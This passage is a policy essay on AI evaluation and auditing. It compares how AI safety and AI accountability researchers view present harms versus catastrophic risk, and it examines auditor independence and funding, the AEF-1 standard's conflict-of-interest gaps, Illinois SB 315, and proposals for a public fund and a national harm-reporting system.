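Roytburg and Miller describe how safety and ethics researchers criticise each other's work. Critics of safety research argue that it diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Critics of ethics research reply that demands such as "justice" are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer.

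The case for focusing on present harms is strong because auditors can measure them. An auditor can count the qualified applicants a hiring tool rejects, identify the groups it treats worst, and test whether a fix worked. Safety researchers answer that a company can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe, so even an unlikely one can deserve attention. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills 8 million people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. However, nobody knows how to measure that probability, so two careful people can reach very different totals.

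The newest rules and agreements prioritise catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 does not include discrimination in its list of dangers, so it would not treat a screening model that wrongly rejected 100,000 job applicants as a catastrophic risk. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments focuses mainly on discrimination, privacy or copyright.

Accountability and safety audits compete less for access than for auditors' time and lawmakers' attention, since a developer could give each kind of auditor the access they need. Stix and Maas argue that present problems, such as surveillance and lost jobs, affect how well a society could cope with more dangerous systems later. There are some signs that the two concerns overlap in practice, since the AI Evaluator Forum cites a mental-health evaluation by Transluce as an early use of AEF-1.

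### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

On this question the evidence favours the accountability community. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in Gujarat, India, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the factory they were auditing. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and had other inspectors recheck some readings, so it can't show how much the payment alone contributed. Other studies found that car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to choose lenient ones, and that inspectors in nearly 17,000 supplier audits were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

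The AI Evaluator Forum asks for less. It wants funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but it doesn't object to a company choosing its evaluators or paying them a fixed fee. Its members accept these terms because no regulator has the staff to assign evaluators to every frontier developer, and refusing to work until one does would leave the models unexamined. An evaluator who has spent months learning a company's systems can also find problems that a newcomer would miss. Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether requiring auditors to rotate improves their work.

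Refusing the fee wouldn't remove the leverage that comes from controlling access, which Chowdhury, who signed the letter, described to Reuters.

An evaluator that refuses a fee still needs funding from someone else. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluation organisations, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would trust the assessment materially less.

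The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in AEF-1. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) states that METR staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write the rules that apply to them.

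Bak-Coleman documents connections but doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding because of them. His argument is about whether the public has good reason to trust the evaluators, so the connections matter even if every report is accurate. Evaluators could close most of the gaps he lists by asking about job offers and publishing their donors' holdings, but not the gap over future access, which the companies control.

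Some in the safety community share this distrust. The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, written by someone whose main concern is human extinction, argues that evaluations became the safety community's flagship project and ended up helping the companies. So the dispute over company-chosen evaluators exists within the safety community as well as between it and the accountability community.

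A public fund would address both Bak-Coleman's concerns and the findings of the trial in Gujarat. Developers could pay a compulsory fee, which a regulator could use to hire and assign evaluators. This would need legislation and a regulator that understands the work. A government could also misuse its control over which evaluators see the most powerful models.

### Whether the agreement has substance

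The accountability and safety communities seem to agree on how to judge real cases, as well as on the terms they use. Both would probably object to Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator. Raji and colleagues, like the evaluators, distrust auditors who have other business with the company, and they cite evidence that such auditors are more lenient. Both communities would also object to a report that concealed its redactions, and both would want auditors to have more access than a chat window provides. This agreement has substance, since companies have resisted some of these demands.

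The two communities differ more over what "independent" means in Illinois, where SB 315 will require developers to hire their own auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Raji and colleagues' evidence suggests that auditors hired by the companies they audit will be too lenient. Supporters can reply that a flawed but legally required audit is better than a voluntary one. That is plausible if lawmakers later change who hires the auditors, but companies used to choosing their own will have a reason to oppose the change.

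The communities disagree most about who should decide what an audit examines. Raji and colleagues criticise an audit of Pymetrics, another maker of hiring software, because the company helped frame the auditors' questions. OpenAI's embedded assessors also agree the scope of their work with the company. The evaluators' letter calls for broad coverage and control over findings, but it doesn't propose a way for people outside the company to start an inquiry. A job applicant who believes a model rejected her unfairly can't ask OpenAI's assessors to investigate.

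Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, much like the one for bad reactions to medicines. Regulators would use the reports to decide whom to audit. Complaints alone would be a poor guide, because studies of city complaint lines have found that people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods under-report problems. Whoever ran the system would have to adjust for that and look for unreported harm.
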